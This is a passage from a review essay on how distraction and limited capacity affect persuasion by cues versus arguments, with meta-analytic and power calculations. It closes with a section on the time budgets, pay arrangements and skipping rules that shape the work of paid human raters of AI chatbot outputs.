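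A shorter exposure gives people less time to think, while missing background knowledge makes the same text harder to understand. Since both had the same result, people may fall back on expertise as a cue whenever they fail to understand a message, whatever the cause. Someone who is busy but can still follow an easy text might need that cue less.

These studies support the claim that cues gain influence. They don't test whether arguments lose influence, because Ratneshwar and Chaiken varied the inventor and how well people understood the description but didn't compare strong and weak arguments.

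Their pilot study suggests another explanation. Participants blamed the source for a message they couldn't understand and thought less of the message as a result. If readers are quicker to blame a novice than an expert for a confusing description, the expert will have an advantage only when the description is confusing. That would produce the same result even if no one applied the rule that experts are usually right.

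### What arousal does to different cues

Pham (1996) challenged the prediction that people with less capacity rely more on cues in general. His three experiments used high arousal, a state of strong physical and mental activation such as excitement or fear. Making people aware of a clock is probably the form of time pressure closest to high arousal, because it can agitate them without reducing their reading time.

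Pham distinguished how diagnostic a cue is from how much capacity it takes to use. A cue is diagnostic if it is informative about what people are judging. A reader can take in a racing driver's or an actor's endorsement of a car at a glance, but only the driver's is fairly diagnostic of the car's handling. A long repair record is also diagnostic, but takes effort to use.

He proposed that arousal has two effects. In the selection effect, aroused people concentrate on diagnostic cues at the expense of nondiagnostic ones. In the representation effect, arousal weakens cues that take a lot of capacity, because people can't form a full enough picture of them. Together, the two effects imply the following:

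| | Takes little capacity | Takes a lot of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Gains influence | Could gain or lose |
| Nondiagnostic | Loses influence | Loses influence for both reasons |

In the usual prediction, arguments are informative and hard to process, and cues are neither. An experimenter who compares an actor's photograph with a page of technical claims changes both how informative the material is and how hard it is to process, so the result can't show which difference mattered. On Pham's account, the photograph should lose influence under arousal even though it is easy to process.

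This seems to conflict with Albarracín and Wyer's finding that distracted students relied more on an irrelevant mood. One possible reason is that arousal narrows attention in a way that a loud conversation doesn't. Another is that the mood seemed informative to students who mistook it for a reaction to the proposal. If people select cues by how informative they seem, they can select a misleading cue as readily as a useful one.

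### Does load penalize arguments or length?

Kruglanski and Thompson argued that cues and arguments work through the same process. In their account, called the unimodel, both are evidence that people use by applying an if-then rule.

In their example, an environmental specialist, Dr. Smith, says that freon destroys the ozone layer and should therefore be prohibited. One reader may agree because they already believe that anything that thins the ozone layer should be prohibited. Another may agree because they believe that experts are right and Dr. Smith is an expert. Both readers need to hold the relevant belief, notice the evidence and connect the two. This is harder when the evidence is long, complicated or unclear, so an argument can be easier to use than a description of the person making it.

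If that is right, many persuasion experiments had a serious confound. Kruglanski and Thompson examined 13 influential studies from the two rival research programs and judged the cue easier to process than the arguments in all of them. Their table shows the cue coming first in ten studies and alongside the arguments in the other three, although they report nine and four in the text. A typical participant learned from a short statement that the source was an expert, then heard several minutes of speech or read a 450-word description. Load or low interest could therefore have reduced the arguments' influence just because they were long and came late.

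Ratneshwar and Chaiken's work is less open to this criticism, because the information about the inventor took up two short paragraphs and was about as long as the product description. But the inventor information still came first, and Kruglanski and Thompson judged it easier to process.

Kruglanski and Thompson tested their account by making the information about the source long. University of Maryland students read a one-page résumé of a Mr. Whittaker and then his letter in favor of comprehensive exams. The résumé described work on either university curricula or physical education for young children. All the students read the same letter, which mixed four fairly weak arguments with two strong ones.

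Some students had to rehearse a nine-digit number while they read the résumé and the letter. A further experiment also included a two-sentence version of the résumé, about 50 words long. On a scale from −4 to 4, the curriculum expert had these advantages over the non-expert:

| Experiment | Information about the source | Cue effect without the number | Cue effect with the number |
|---|---|---|---|
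| Second | One page | 1.45 | −0.74 |
| Third | One page | 1.86 | −1.08 |
| Third | Two sentences | 1.09 | 1.86 |

The load removed the expert's advantage when students read a page about him, but not when they read two sentences. The difference between the two versions in the third experiment was statistically reliable (p < .02). The effort needed to use expertise as a cue therefore depends on how people learn about it.

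The effect of the two-sentence version rose from 1.09 to 1.86 under load, but with only about 16 students in each group, the increase could easily be due to chance. These results fit the idea that a short cue keeps its influence under load at least as well as the idea that it gains influence.

With the one-page résumé, distracted students agreed more with the non-expert than with the expert. The unimodel doesn't predict this reversal, because people who can't use a résumé should respond equally to both sources. Combining the published statistics from the two experiments gives a rough estimate of 0.9 points for the reversal, with a standard error a little under 0.5. This could be chance, but it is close enough to significance to make the experiment worth repeating.

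It is also unclear which step of the students' reasoning the distraction impaired. Students in both experiments rated the curriculum expert as more expert, but Kruglanski and Thompson report these ratings for distracted and undistracted students together. Distracted students may have missed the expertise shown in his résumé, or they may have recognized it without using it to judge his proposal, much as students in the 1976 tuition experiment recalled arguments without being influenced by their quality.

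Two other experiments varied involvement instead of capacity. In the first, the one-page résumé had more effect when the exams might come to the students' own university. The expert's advantage was 1.17 points in that case and −0.53 points when the exams would affect only students elsewhere. By contrast, Chaiken had found that likability influenced only the less involved students. Involvement can therefore increase a cue's influence when the cue takes work to understand.

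The last experiment had no cue. Its 174 students read two one-sentence arguments and then six longer ones, and Kruglanski and Thompson varied the quality of each set separately. As is usual with cues, the short arguments had a larger effect on students who thought the exams were at least ten years away. Among these students, strong short arguments raised agreement by 1.27 points over weak ones, while the quality of the longer arguments made a difference of only 0.08. Among students who expected the exams the following year, the differences were 0.20 for the short arguments and 1.61 for the longer ones.

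This is good evidence that researchers had read too much into the contrast between cues and arguments. But it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of order, because the short arguments always came first. None of the four experiments compared long cues with equally long arguments under load, which would be the most direct test of whether the two lose influence at the same rate.

### The defense of two processes

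*Psychological Inquiry* published 15 commentaries on the proposal, including ones from groups led by Petty and Chaiken, who developed the two rival models. The main point in dispute is in the title of Manstead and van der Pligt's commentary, *One process or two? Quantitative and qualitative distinctions in models of persuasion* (1999). One process is enough if careful and casual readers do the same thing in different amounts, but not if casual readers do something different, such as liking a product because of the music that accompanies it.

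Petty and Cacioppo's model can accommodate much of the new evidence because it never required cues to be simple. A student who works through a page about Mr. Whittaker's research is thinking hard about whether to trust him, so the model can explain why having to remember a nine-digit number interferes. The model also allows a source's expertise to affect how people interpret ambiguous arguments, and there was plenty of room for this in Kruglanski and Thompson's letter, which mixed strong and weak arguments.

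Kruglanski and Thompson tested this last explanation using the thoughts that students listed. The long résumé seemed to work through thoughts about the exams in general and new arguments that students came up with themselves, rather than by changing what they thought of the letter's arguments. With the two-sentence résumé, however, thoughts about the letter's arguments helped account for the effect of expertise, as a defender of two processes would expect. The students listed these thoughts after giving their opinions, so the opinions may also have shaped the thoughts.

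Defenders can also cite evidence on how long opinions last, since both models predict that those based on careful reading last longer. In a 1985 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker gave students a strong message from a prestigious source or a weak message from an unprestigious one. The difference in attitudes lasted 10 to 14 days among students for whom the topic was relevant, but not among the others. Petty and Cacioppo inferred that the first group had relied on the arguments and the second on the source. Kruglanski and Thompson object that the better arguments always came with the better source, so the experiment can't show which one either group used. Attitudes based on careful thought about the source might have lasted just as long.

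Neither side changed its position. Kruglanski and Thompson answered their critics in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999), and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) later extended the single-process view to judgment in general. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, still describe two distinct modes. The disagreement matters less than it may seem for predicting what distracted people will do. Both sides can accept that people can still use a short label under a load that stops them from using a page of biography. Under either theory, an experimenter studying how load affects the use of cues needs to measure how hard each cue is to use.

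### When the arguments supply the cue

People can also judge a source's expertise from what the source says. If a stranger gives excellent reasons for a policy, a reader may conclude that the stranger knows the subject and trust the recommendation for that reason. Strong arguments would then persuade this reader partly through the rule that experts can be trusted.

In *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion*, Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004) discuss an experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) in which students heard a case for comprehensive exams attributed to either a high school class or a commission chaired by a Princeton professor. The researchers asked students how qualified the author was and told them to disregard how they felt about the content. The quality of the arguments still affected their answers far more than the description of the source did (F = 39.20 against 4.86).

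Petty and colleagues concluded that students who cared about the topic relied on the arguments and ignored the source's expertise. Reimer and colleagues point out that those students could have ignored the label describing the source's expertise, judged that expertise from the arguments, and relied on their own judgment of it.

They looked for this with 97 psychology students at the University of Basel, who read an article proposing fewer compulsory credits in biological psychology. Its author was either a psychology student finishing a master's degree or a younger chemistry student. The readers rated the author's expertise on a scale from −4 to 4:

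| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology student | 1.84 | 0.02 |
| Chemistry student | 0.96 | −0.50 |

Better arguments raised the author's apparent expertise by 1.64 points on average, while labeling the author a psychologist rather than a chemist raised it by 0.70. Readers thought a chemist who argued well knew the psychology regulations better than a psychologist who argued poorly. The label had no reliable effect on readers' opinion of the proposal, but the label wasn't very strong, since even the psychologist was a student from another university.

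*On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* (Reimer, Mata and colleagues, 2005) estimated how much this inference contributes. In a study of 100 students that used similar materials, the standardized effect of argument quality on attitudes fell from .54 to .38, a drop of about 30%, after the analysis accounted for the author's perceived expertise. That is probably an upper estimate of the inference's contribution, because students who liked the proposal for other reasons may have credited its author with expertise as a result.

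Two follow-up studies suggest that people who think they know little about a topic rely on this route more. In one, readers visited a website that recommended a vaccination for travelers to India. The author's perceived expertise helped explain the effect of argument quality only among those who rated their own knowledge as low, and the pattern was the same four weeks later.

A wide argument-quality gap is therefore weaker evidence of scrutiny than it appears. A reader may notice that the arguments are specific and well informed, conclude that the author is competent, and never consider whether those arguments justify the proposal. None of these studies reduced people's capacity, so they can't show whether distracted readers still make this inference. Distraction should make it harder, because readers have to judge at least some of the arguments before they can draw any conclusion about the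 author. Distraction could then narrow the gap partly by keeping readers from recognizing how competent the author is.

### What makes a cue cheap?

A printed title such as "professor" avoids most of that work because someone else has already made the judgment. The reader also needs a rule to apply to the title, and most readers already know the rule that experts are usually right. Kruglanski and Thompson distinguish the attention a person has to spare from the beliefs that come readily to mind, and a cue takes less attention to use when it draws on such a belief. A professional certificate that only specialists recognize might be just as short and informative, but most readers would have to work out what it means.

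Some arguments also take little thought to process. Kruglanski and Thompson cite a 1997 study by Howard in which distracted people found a familiar saying, such as not putting all your eggs in one basket, more persuasive than a less familiar phrase of similar length and meaning. Listeners had to think about only the less familiar phrase.

The timing of a cue probably matters as well. A reader who learns that the author is an expert before a second task begins can process that fact at full capacity, and afterward only has to remember it. If the credentials come at the end of a long article, the reader may run out of time before reaching them. Length takes even less effort to use, since a reader can see that a text is long without reading it, and can apply the rule that long messages are probably strong without understanding them.

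## How strong is the evidence on distraction as a whole?

Most experiments on distraction and persuasion were small, and their results conflict on whether distraction makes people easier or harder to persuade. Reviewers have looked at the experiments together to find a general answer. Baron, Baron and Miller published an early narrative review in 1973, weighing the studies in prose without averaging their results. They saw no good reason to prefer thought disruption to effort justification. Very few experimenters had compared strong with weak messages by then, so there was little evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

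### Two kinds of distraction

In a 1986 meta-analysis, Buller averaged the results of 38 studies. He separated distractions caused by the speaker from distractions unrelated to the message. Speakers can distract an audience by standing too close, using intense language or gesturing out of time with their words. Unrelated distractions include flashing lights and, in a 1965 experiment that Stiff and Mongeau mention, eating while reading.

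When the speaker caused the distraction, its effect depended on the speaker's credibility. Distraction correlated .15 with attitude change for highly credible speakers and −.10 for less credible ones. If the distracted and undistracted groups were about equal in size, these correlations correspond to a rise in persuasion of roughly 0.3 standard deviations for the highly credible speakers and a drop of roughly 0.2 for the others, which widens the credible speakers' advantage by about half a standard deviation.

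This result may not show that people rely more on cues when a second task leaves them less able to think. This kind of distraction had almost no relation to counterarguing (.00) or recall (−.02), so there is little sign that the listeners were short of processing capacity. They may have paid more attention to the speaker instead.

Buller concluded that distraction unrelated to the message, like a second task or a noisy room, generally reduces attitude change because people understand less of the message, though he called the effect "moderate at best." He found little support for the idea that distraction works by blocking counterarguments.

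Stiff and Mongeau describe distraction used as a sales technique in a 1970s waterbed shop, where a second salesman interrupted with a tasteless joke just as the customer was about to ask questions. Former salespeople told the customer that such interruptions were routine and effective. They may have been right about interruptions, which pause a message without competing with it. In five studies by Kupor and Tormala (2015), interruptions led to more favorable thoughts and stronger intentions to act, perhaps because people became curious about what came next. Buller's average gives less reason to expect the same from a distraction that runs alongside the message.

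### Was the test of counterarguing fair?

According to Stiff and Mongeau, Buller found that distraction was consistently more closely tied to poor comprehension than to reduced counterarguing. They also write that comprehension was negatively correlated with attitude change, which would mean people who understood more changed their minds less. That is probably a slip, since Buller's explanation depends on the opposite being true.

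The comparison between distraction's effects on comprehension and on counterarguments favors comprehension, partly because it averages over strong and weak messages. A strong message draws few objections, so distraction has few to block, but distraction can reduce comprehension of either kind. Averaging therefore dilutes the effect on counterarguments more than the effect on comprehension.

The other reason is measurement error. Suppose distraction correlates −.30 with both people's true comprehension and their true counterarguing. If half the variation in thought lists is noise, the correlation with listed counterarguments will be about −.21. If 20% of the variation in comprehension scores is noise, the correlation with those scores will be about −.27. An analyst could wrongly conclude that distraction is more strongly related to comprehension than to counterarguing.

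Buller acknowledged that problems with the measures may have prevented a fair test of the counterarguing hypothesis. But better measures might not support the hypothesis either, since counterarguing increased with distraction on Romer's more direct measure.

The strength of the distraction may matter too. Stiff and Mongeau note that only a fairly strong distraction reduces comprehension enough to make a message less persuasive. In the main 1976 tuition experiment, medium distraction closed the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments without reducing recall. Comprehension would therefore look more important in a set of studies that used heavy distractions than in a set that used lighter ones.

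### What an average can hide

Buller's overall result seems to conflict with the 1976 experiments, in which distraction made weak messages more persuasive and strong ones less so. But an average that combines messages of both kinds can't test that pattern. Suppose distraction raises agreement by 0.5 standard deviations after every weak message and lowers it by 0.5 after every strong one. The average over ten studies then depends on which messages the experimenters happened to use:

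| Studies with a weak message | Studies with a strong message | Average effect of distraction on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 8 | −0.3 |

In every row, distraction narrows the gap between strong and weak messages by one standard deviation. A reviewer who saw only the last column could conclude that distraction helps persuasion, hurts it or does nothing, depending on the row.

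An average of −0.2 could also arise if distraction lowered agreement by 0.2 after every message, whatever its quality. The gap would then stay the same, and people would tell the arguments apart as well as before. Results would vary more between studies in the first case than in the second, but variation alone can't identify the cause, because Buller found that the effect also varied with the type of distraction.

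If the effects on weak and strong messages are equally large, the average can be negative only if most of the messages were strong. It is hard to say whether that was true of Buller's studies. Many early experimenters chose unwelcome positions because they expected people to object, which suggests the messages were weak. But an experimenter who hopes to change opinions has a reason to write good arguments.

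Buller's reference list includes the 1976 experiments and Regan and Cheng's comparison of a convincing message with an unconvincing one. But his main results group studies by the source of the distraction, so they can't show whether distraction reduces the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments.

Researchers could ask new readers to rate the old messages, then sort the studies by argument quality. That would help, but the messages also differed in topic, length and difficulty, any of which could explain a difference between studies with strong arguments and studies with weak ones. The raters would also need a definition of "strong". Areni and Lutz argued in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (1988) that earlier experiments had confused the strength of an argument with the desirability of the outcome it promised. Experiments that themselves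 vary argument quality avoid most of these problems, even if there are fewer such experiments.

*Persuasion* (Allen and Preiss, 1998) collects meta-analyses on many aspects of the subject, including Buller and Hall's later chapter on distraction. A new review can correct averaging errors and add recent studies. But it isn't independent evidence where it reuses the same experiments, and it can't supply a comparison that the experimenters never made.

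### Multitasking and more favorable attitudes

Newer research concerns media multitasking, such as looking at a phone while watching television. *Media Multitasking Effects on Cognitive vs. Attitudinal Outcomes* (Jeong and Hwang, 2016) reviewed 49 studies on understanding and persuasion. Multitasking worsened cognitive outcomes but made attitudes more favorable.

Multitasking impaired cognition more when people had less control over the media, when the two tasks were unrelated, and when the tasks were physically far apart. The classic laboratory procedure meets the first two conditions, because students listen to a recording they can't pause while doing an unrelated task. It may therefore impair understanding more than much everyday multitasking does.

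The result for attitudes goes in the opposite direction from Buller's. The mix of messages could explain this, since seven weak messages and three strong ones would give an average of +0.2 in the example above. That mix is plausible because advertisements often contain little argument. But being able to explain both results doesn't support thought disruption, because the account could fit an average of either sign as long as nobody has measured the mix.

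Jeong and Hwang's result is more of a problem for a pure comprehension account, which predicts that worse understanding will reduce persuasion. Stiff and Mongeau cite an earlier experiment by the same two researchers in which multitasking reduced both comprehension and counterarguing. If both fall, people miss some reasons to agree and fail to think of some reasons to disagree, and their attitudes depend on which loss is larger. It is also possible that people who are enjoying a television program feel better about whatever else is in front of them.

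### The better-documented loss is in understanding

Researchers agree much more about reading. In *Auditory Distraction During Reading*, a Bayesian meta-analysis of 65 studies, background noise, speech and music each slightly but reliably impaired reading performance. The harm to comprehension did not generally differ between adults and children. Intelligible speech and music with lyrics did the most harm, so Albarracín and Wyer's loud conversation was a good choice of distraction, at least for interfering with reading.

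*Distractions in digital reading* (Shen, 2025) found a larger effect across 124 comparisons from 32 studies. Distraction lowered comprehension by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% interval 0.40 to 0.89). At that size, the average distracted reader would score better than only about 26% of undistracted readers. Despite the title, people read on paper in 84 of the comparisons.

| Distraction | Change in comprehension | 95% interval |
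|---|---|---|
| Television | −0.82 | −1.28 to −0.36 |
| Music | −0.82 | −1.54 to −0.10 |
| Noise | −0.48 | −0.76 to −0.21 |
| Instant messages | −0.30 | −0.53 to −0.07 |
| Interruptions | −0.21 | −0.49 to 0.07 |

These differences were not statistically significant (p = .076), although Shen's discussion treats the type of distraction as an important influence. Study design made a clearer difference. The average loss was 0.81 when researchers compared different people with and without distraction, but 0.32 when they tested the same people both ways. Testing the same people removes differences in reading ability between the groups, so the smaller figure may be more accurate, although the two sets of studies could also have used different distractions.

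The average is of little use for predicting the effect of a particular distraction. Shen's estimate of the variation between comparisons implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 around the average of −0.64. If the true effects follow a normal curve, distraction would *improve* comprehension in more than a quarter of cases. That is hard to believe, which suggests that some of the variation comes from differences in tests and procedures. Shen's estimate of the variation may also be wrong, because it lies outside its published confidence interval.

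The analysis also appears to treat the 124 comparisons as independent, though each study contributed nearly four on average. If comparisons from the same study added no separate information, the interval around the average would be about twice as wide. It would still exclude zero, so the conclusion that distraction harms comprehension doesn't depend on this assumption.

Shen found no sign that distraction did more harm when readers had a time limit. The loss was 0.61 with a limit and 0.70 without one. This isn't good evidence that hurry is harmless, because a limit can be too generous to make anyone hurry, and both groups may have changed their reading speed in response to the distraction.

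Both reading reviews measure understanding rather than persuasion. We can't use their results to estimate how much scrutiny is lost, because recall and the argument-quality gap don't necessarily fall together, as the 1976 tuition experiment and Sparks and Areni's scanner experiment both suggest.

### Small groups and large effects

To test whether distraction impairs scrutiny, an experimenter needs four groups, with strong or weak arguments and with or without distraction. The quantity of interest is the change in the gap. Because it combines four group means, its standard error is 2/√n standard deviations, where n is the number of people in each group. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real change, the experiment needs approximately these numbers:

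| Gap without distraction | Gap with distraction | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 31 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 125 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 500 | 2,000 |

Macmillan's textbook figure presents the effect as settled, but it uses the smaller of the 1976 experiments, which concerned a tuition cut and had 54 students. If the four groups were equal, each had 13 or 14 students. With groups of that size, a change in the gap has to be at least about 1.1 standard deviations to reach significance. If distraction actually narrows the gap by half a standard deviation, any significant result in the expected direction will be more than twice the true size. Journals tend to prefer significant results, so the published effects are probably too large on average even if every experimenter was careful.

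Albarracín and Wyer's two experiments show how a single result can mislead. Distraction reduced the gap by 1.99 points when students had five minutes to read, but did not reduce it when they had ten. If the extra time made no difference, the two results can be averaged. Weighted by sample size, the average is a reduction of about 0.6 points with a standard error of about 0.5, which doesn't reliably show that distraction narrowed the gap. The extra time may have mattered, but then only the first experiment, with 83 students, supports the effect.

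Nobody seems to have published a preregistered replication of distraction's effect on how much more persuasive strong arguments are than weak ones. Guyer and colleagues preregistered an experiment with strong and weak arguments, but they varied the speed of the speaker's voice, not distraction. *Plausibility matters* repeated the Hopi experiment, which had no arguments to weigh. The case for the distraction effect still depends largely on a few older experiments, such as those from 1976 and the one on mood by Bless and colleagues.

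### The same students and the same exam

Almost all of these experiments used students. University students also account for 106 of the 124 comparisons in Shen's review, where their comprehension suffered more than schoolchildren's, but not significantly (p = .105). That comparison didn't test older adults, though it gives no clear reason to expect them to respond very differently. People with years of practice at judging arguments might need less capacity for it. They might also have firmer habits, such as trusting certain sources, that they keep following when distracted.

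The narrow range of messages is a more serious limitation. Experimenters typically write one strong message and one weak one, often about tuition or comprehensive exams, and several have adapted the same exam arguments. Adding participants gives a better estimate of how distraction affects responses to that pair of messages, but not of how much the effect would differ for another pair.

Suppose distraction narrows the gap by 0.5 standard deviations on average, but the effect varies across pairs of messages with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true effect would then lie between −0.1 and 1.1 for about 95% of pairs. An experiment with one pair and 10,000 participants could measure that pair's effect precisely, but that effect could still be far from the average. With 16 pairs, chosen from a wide range of topics and flaws, variation between messages would add an error of only about 0.15 in either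 direction.

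## How much time do paid raters of AI outputs get for each item?

Most of the students in these experiments judged only one message, whereas raters judge one item after another and someone usually times them. A rater's time budget is the number of minutes per item that a company allows, expects or pays for, and these three numbers can differ. Published accounts range from one minute to two hours, but most of the specific figures are five minutes or less. Most of them concern Google's contractors and come from workers or internal documents.

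### From opening an item to submitting it

In 2023, raters working on Google's chatbot saw a user's prompt with two possible responses and had to pick the better one, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarizes a report by Insider. *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes one such item, a pair of answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care.

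Raters apply written guidelines to each response. Google's had six points, including how specific, up to date and coherent the answer was. Raters also had to look for harmful content and misleading claims, using what they already knew or a "quick web search." The instructions for judging helpfulness included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which counted as a minor error. Another example concerned evidence for the right dose of a blood pressure drug, where a wrong number could hurt someone.

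The rater then gives a score. Business Insider's *Google's ChatGPT rival is trained by workers who are under pressure* (2023) describes a scale from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful." On some projects, the rater also writes feedback justifying the score. After submitting the item, the rater gets another if one is available.

A few minutes may be enough to do what the guidelines ask but not nearly enough to find out whether an answer is true. Google also told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation rather than whether answers were correct.

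### The reported times

Raters told Insider in 2023 that they had between 60 seconds, the shortest limit reported, and several minutes per task, and some said they ended up guessing about technical subjects. One described the work as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task." Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the contractor Appen, gave a less extreme ratio in June 2023, saying that raters could get two minutes for something that would take 15 (Fortune, 2023). The limits in these accounts are probably more reliable than the estimates of how long the work should take, because raters can see the limit on a timer but must judge for themselves what a proper check requires.

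Alba's figure is the best supported because it comes from documents, which set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. But the figure doesn't show how many items had a deadline that short.

Stackhouse also told Alba that an AI system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that its suppliers, as the employers, determine working conditions. Alba reports no denial of the three-minute deadlines, and Appen did not respond. Google added that ratings "don't directly impact the output" of its models, which does not rule out an indirect effect through the learned model of ratings that RLHF uses.

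Later accounts are similar. In Fortune (2024), a Google Search rater in Oklahoma says she has a few minutes, on a timer, to label each search result. She calls this "less time than it takes to do the job right."

The most detailed recent source is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Three workers at different companies mentioned having five minutes per task. One checked facts all day, another had to read, grade and comment on essay-length responses, and the third had to decide whether YouTube videos, which could last three hours, broke the rules. These tasks differ so much that the five-minute figure probably wasn't based on how long each one takes.

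The worker with the essays also described longer time limits, with a one-hour maximum on some projects and a two-hour slot for provoking a model into misbehaving.

### What fits into the minutes

At 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for silent reading, two responses of 500 words take about four minutes to read once. Two responses of 150 words take a little over one. The time left for everything else depends heavily on which kind the rater gets:

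| Time budget | Left after two 500-word responses | Left after two 150-word responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | None (3:10 short) | None (0:15 short) |
| 3 minutes | None (1:10 short) | 1:45 |
| 5 minutes | 0:50 | 3:45 |
| 15 minutes | 10:50 | 13:45 |

A rater who reads at this pace and has three minutes for two long responses would finish the first and get less than halfway through the second. To finish both, the rater would have to read at 333 words a minute and then choose immediately. The deadline would be much less severe for short answers, so we can't judge how severe it was without knowing how long the answers were.

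Even 15 minutes can be too short to check every claim in a pair of responses. Suppose each 500-word response makes ten claims that could be wrong, a quick search takes a minute, and writing the justification takes two. Checking all twenty claims would take 20 minutes, but after reading the responses and allowing time to write, the rater has just under nine. If one of the twenty claims is false and the rater checks eight at random, the chance of finding it is 40%. A rater who knows the subject can do better by checking the claims that look suspicious, but one who doesn't may do no better than random, or worse if the false claim is the plausible one.

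None of this includes time for reading the prompt, looking up a guideline or going back to compare the two responses.

### Limits, averages and unpaid minutes

Companies enforce these budgets in several ways, and two raters with the same number of minutes can face quite different pressure.

Some projects on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, have a hard time limit for each item, according to a former worker quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. When the time runs out, the item expires and the worker is paid nothing for it. A rater 55 minutes into a one-hour item therefore has a strong reason to submit whatever is ready.

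A target is looser, and 69% of survey respondents had to meet one, called an "average estimated time," or AET. More than half of them said the AETs were often too short to do the task accurately. If the target really applies to an average, a rater can save time on easy items and spend it on hard ones. With an AET of five minutes, nine items at four minutes each leave 14 minutes for the tenth. This only works if easy items are common and nobody objects to the slow one. A worker at the staffing firm Digitive said her employer closely monitored her handling time, and another recalled a manager telling raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project.

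Some workers also said they lose pay when they exceed the allotted time. The Telus worker who reviewed videos said that spending ten minutes on a five-minute item earned five minutes' pay, but prefaced this with "I think what is going on," so the actual rule may be different.

Piece pay needs no timer at all. A worker quoted in Time's *Side Hustle or Scam* said that the platform DataAnnotation pays by the task or by the hour, depending on the project. These invented rates show what a rater would earn per hour of work under three arrangements:

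| Minutes per item | $1.50 per item | $15 an hour, up to five minutes per item | $15 an hour, all time paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $30.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 5 | $18.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 6 | $15.00 | $12.50 | $15.00 |
| 10 | $9.00 | $7.50 | $15.00 |

Raters paid per item earn more the faster they work, so a rater who spends six minutes on each item instead of three earns half as much per hour. If hourly pay is capped at five minutes per item, a rater gains nothing by finishing in three minutes, but any time past five is unpaid. Only hourly pay without a cap lets a rater who has already spent five minutes on an item check one more claim without losing money.

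The table applies only if another item is always waiting, and often none is. About two thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A rater with capped hourly pay and an empty queue does best by using all five minutes, while one who expects other people to take the next item has a reason to hurry. The Oklahoma rater couldn't see how many tasks were lined up behind the current one, so she couldn't tell which situation she was in.

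Carelessness can cost raters money too. A GlobalLogic worker in the survey said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy, and 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. This should discourage random clicking, but it gives raters less reason to make checks that the company's quality tests won't detect. Only 14% of respondents thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear.

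### When raters may no longer skip

Raters need less time if they can skip unfamiliar subjects. Until late 2024, Google's contractor GlobalLogic told people rating Gemini, Google's AI model, to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or math. It then told them to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked the expertise. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) gives both versions, based on reporting by TechCrunch.

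Suppose a rater needs four minutes for a familiar item and 20 for an unfamiliar one, and one item in ten is unfamiliar. If the rater can skip the unfamiliar ones, the average is four minutes and a five-minute target leaves time to spare. If not, the average rises to 5.6 minutes and the same target is too short.

The rater can avoid this by taking the new instruction literally and scoring only what is easy to understand. Google told TechCrunch that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, which supports that reading. The item can then still be finished in the allotted time, but only because nobody has checked the specialized part. The note about missing expertise would help if whoever uses the ratings gave such ratings less weight on accuracy.

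Insider reported that raters were already guessing about technical topics in 2023, so the old rule had not solved the problem everywhere. Skipping also continued after the rule changed. In the 2025 survey, more than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally escalated or skipped tasks because the AET was too short, and a third did so every week. The survey covered 28 vendors, and the rule about Gemini may not have applied to most of them. Still, 46% said that several times a week or more, they got tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

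### Experts paid by the hour

By 2026, AI companies were also hiring many raters for their professional knowledge, which should make unfamiliar items rarer. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which reports on an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, says Outlier advertised up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States to evaluate AI responses. Cardiologists write complicated cases, review a model's reports and rank its answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* gives an advertised rate of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

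Such rates are unusual, and they are advertised maximums, which may be well above what most experts receive. In figures from the payroll company Deel, reported in ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*, 6% of AI trainers earned more than $100 an hour, while 30% earned between $15 and $20.

An expert paid by the hour has no reason of their own to hurry, but the client has more reason to hurry them, because ten more minutes on an item costs $30 at $180 an hour, compared with $2.50 at $15. A client paying the higher rate presumably wants careful work, but will also want to know how the expert spent the time. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, requires them to install time-tracking software. The software is meant to confirm that they are working during billable hours and are not using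 AI to critique the AI, which Mercor says it has caught some of them doing. A rater who hands the checking to a chatbot can meet almost any deadline, so the client can't judge from a fast time how carefully a person read the answer.

Experts' time budgets seem to have shrunk as well. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist who uses the name Victoria said that a leading AI lab dramatically cut the time for each task soon after she started, and that she got no pay for assignments that ran over. Infobae cites interviews by the journalist Josh Dzieza with more than 30 platform workers, nearly all of whom described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. Neither account gives the number of minutes experts now get.

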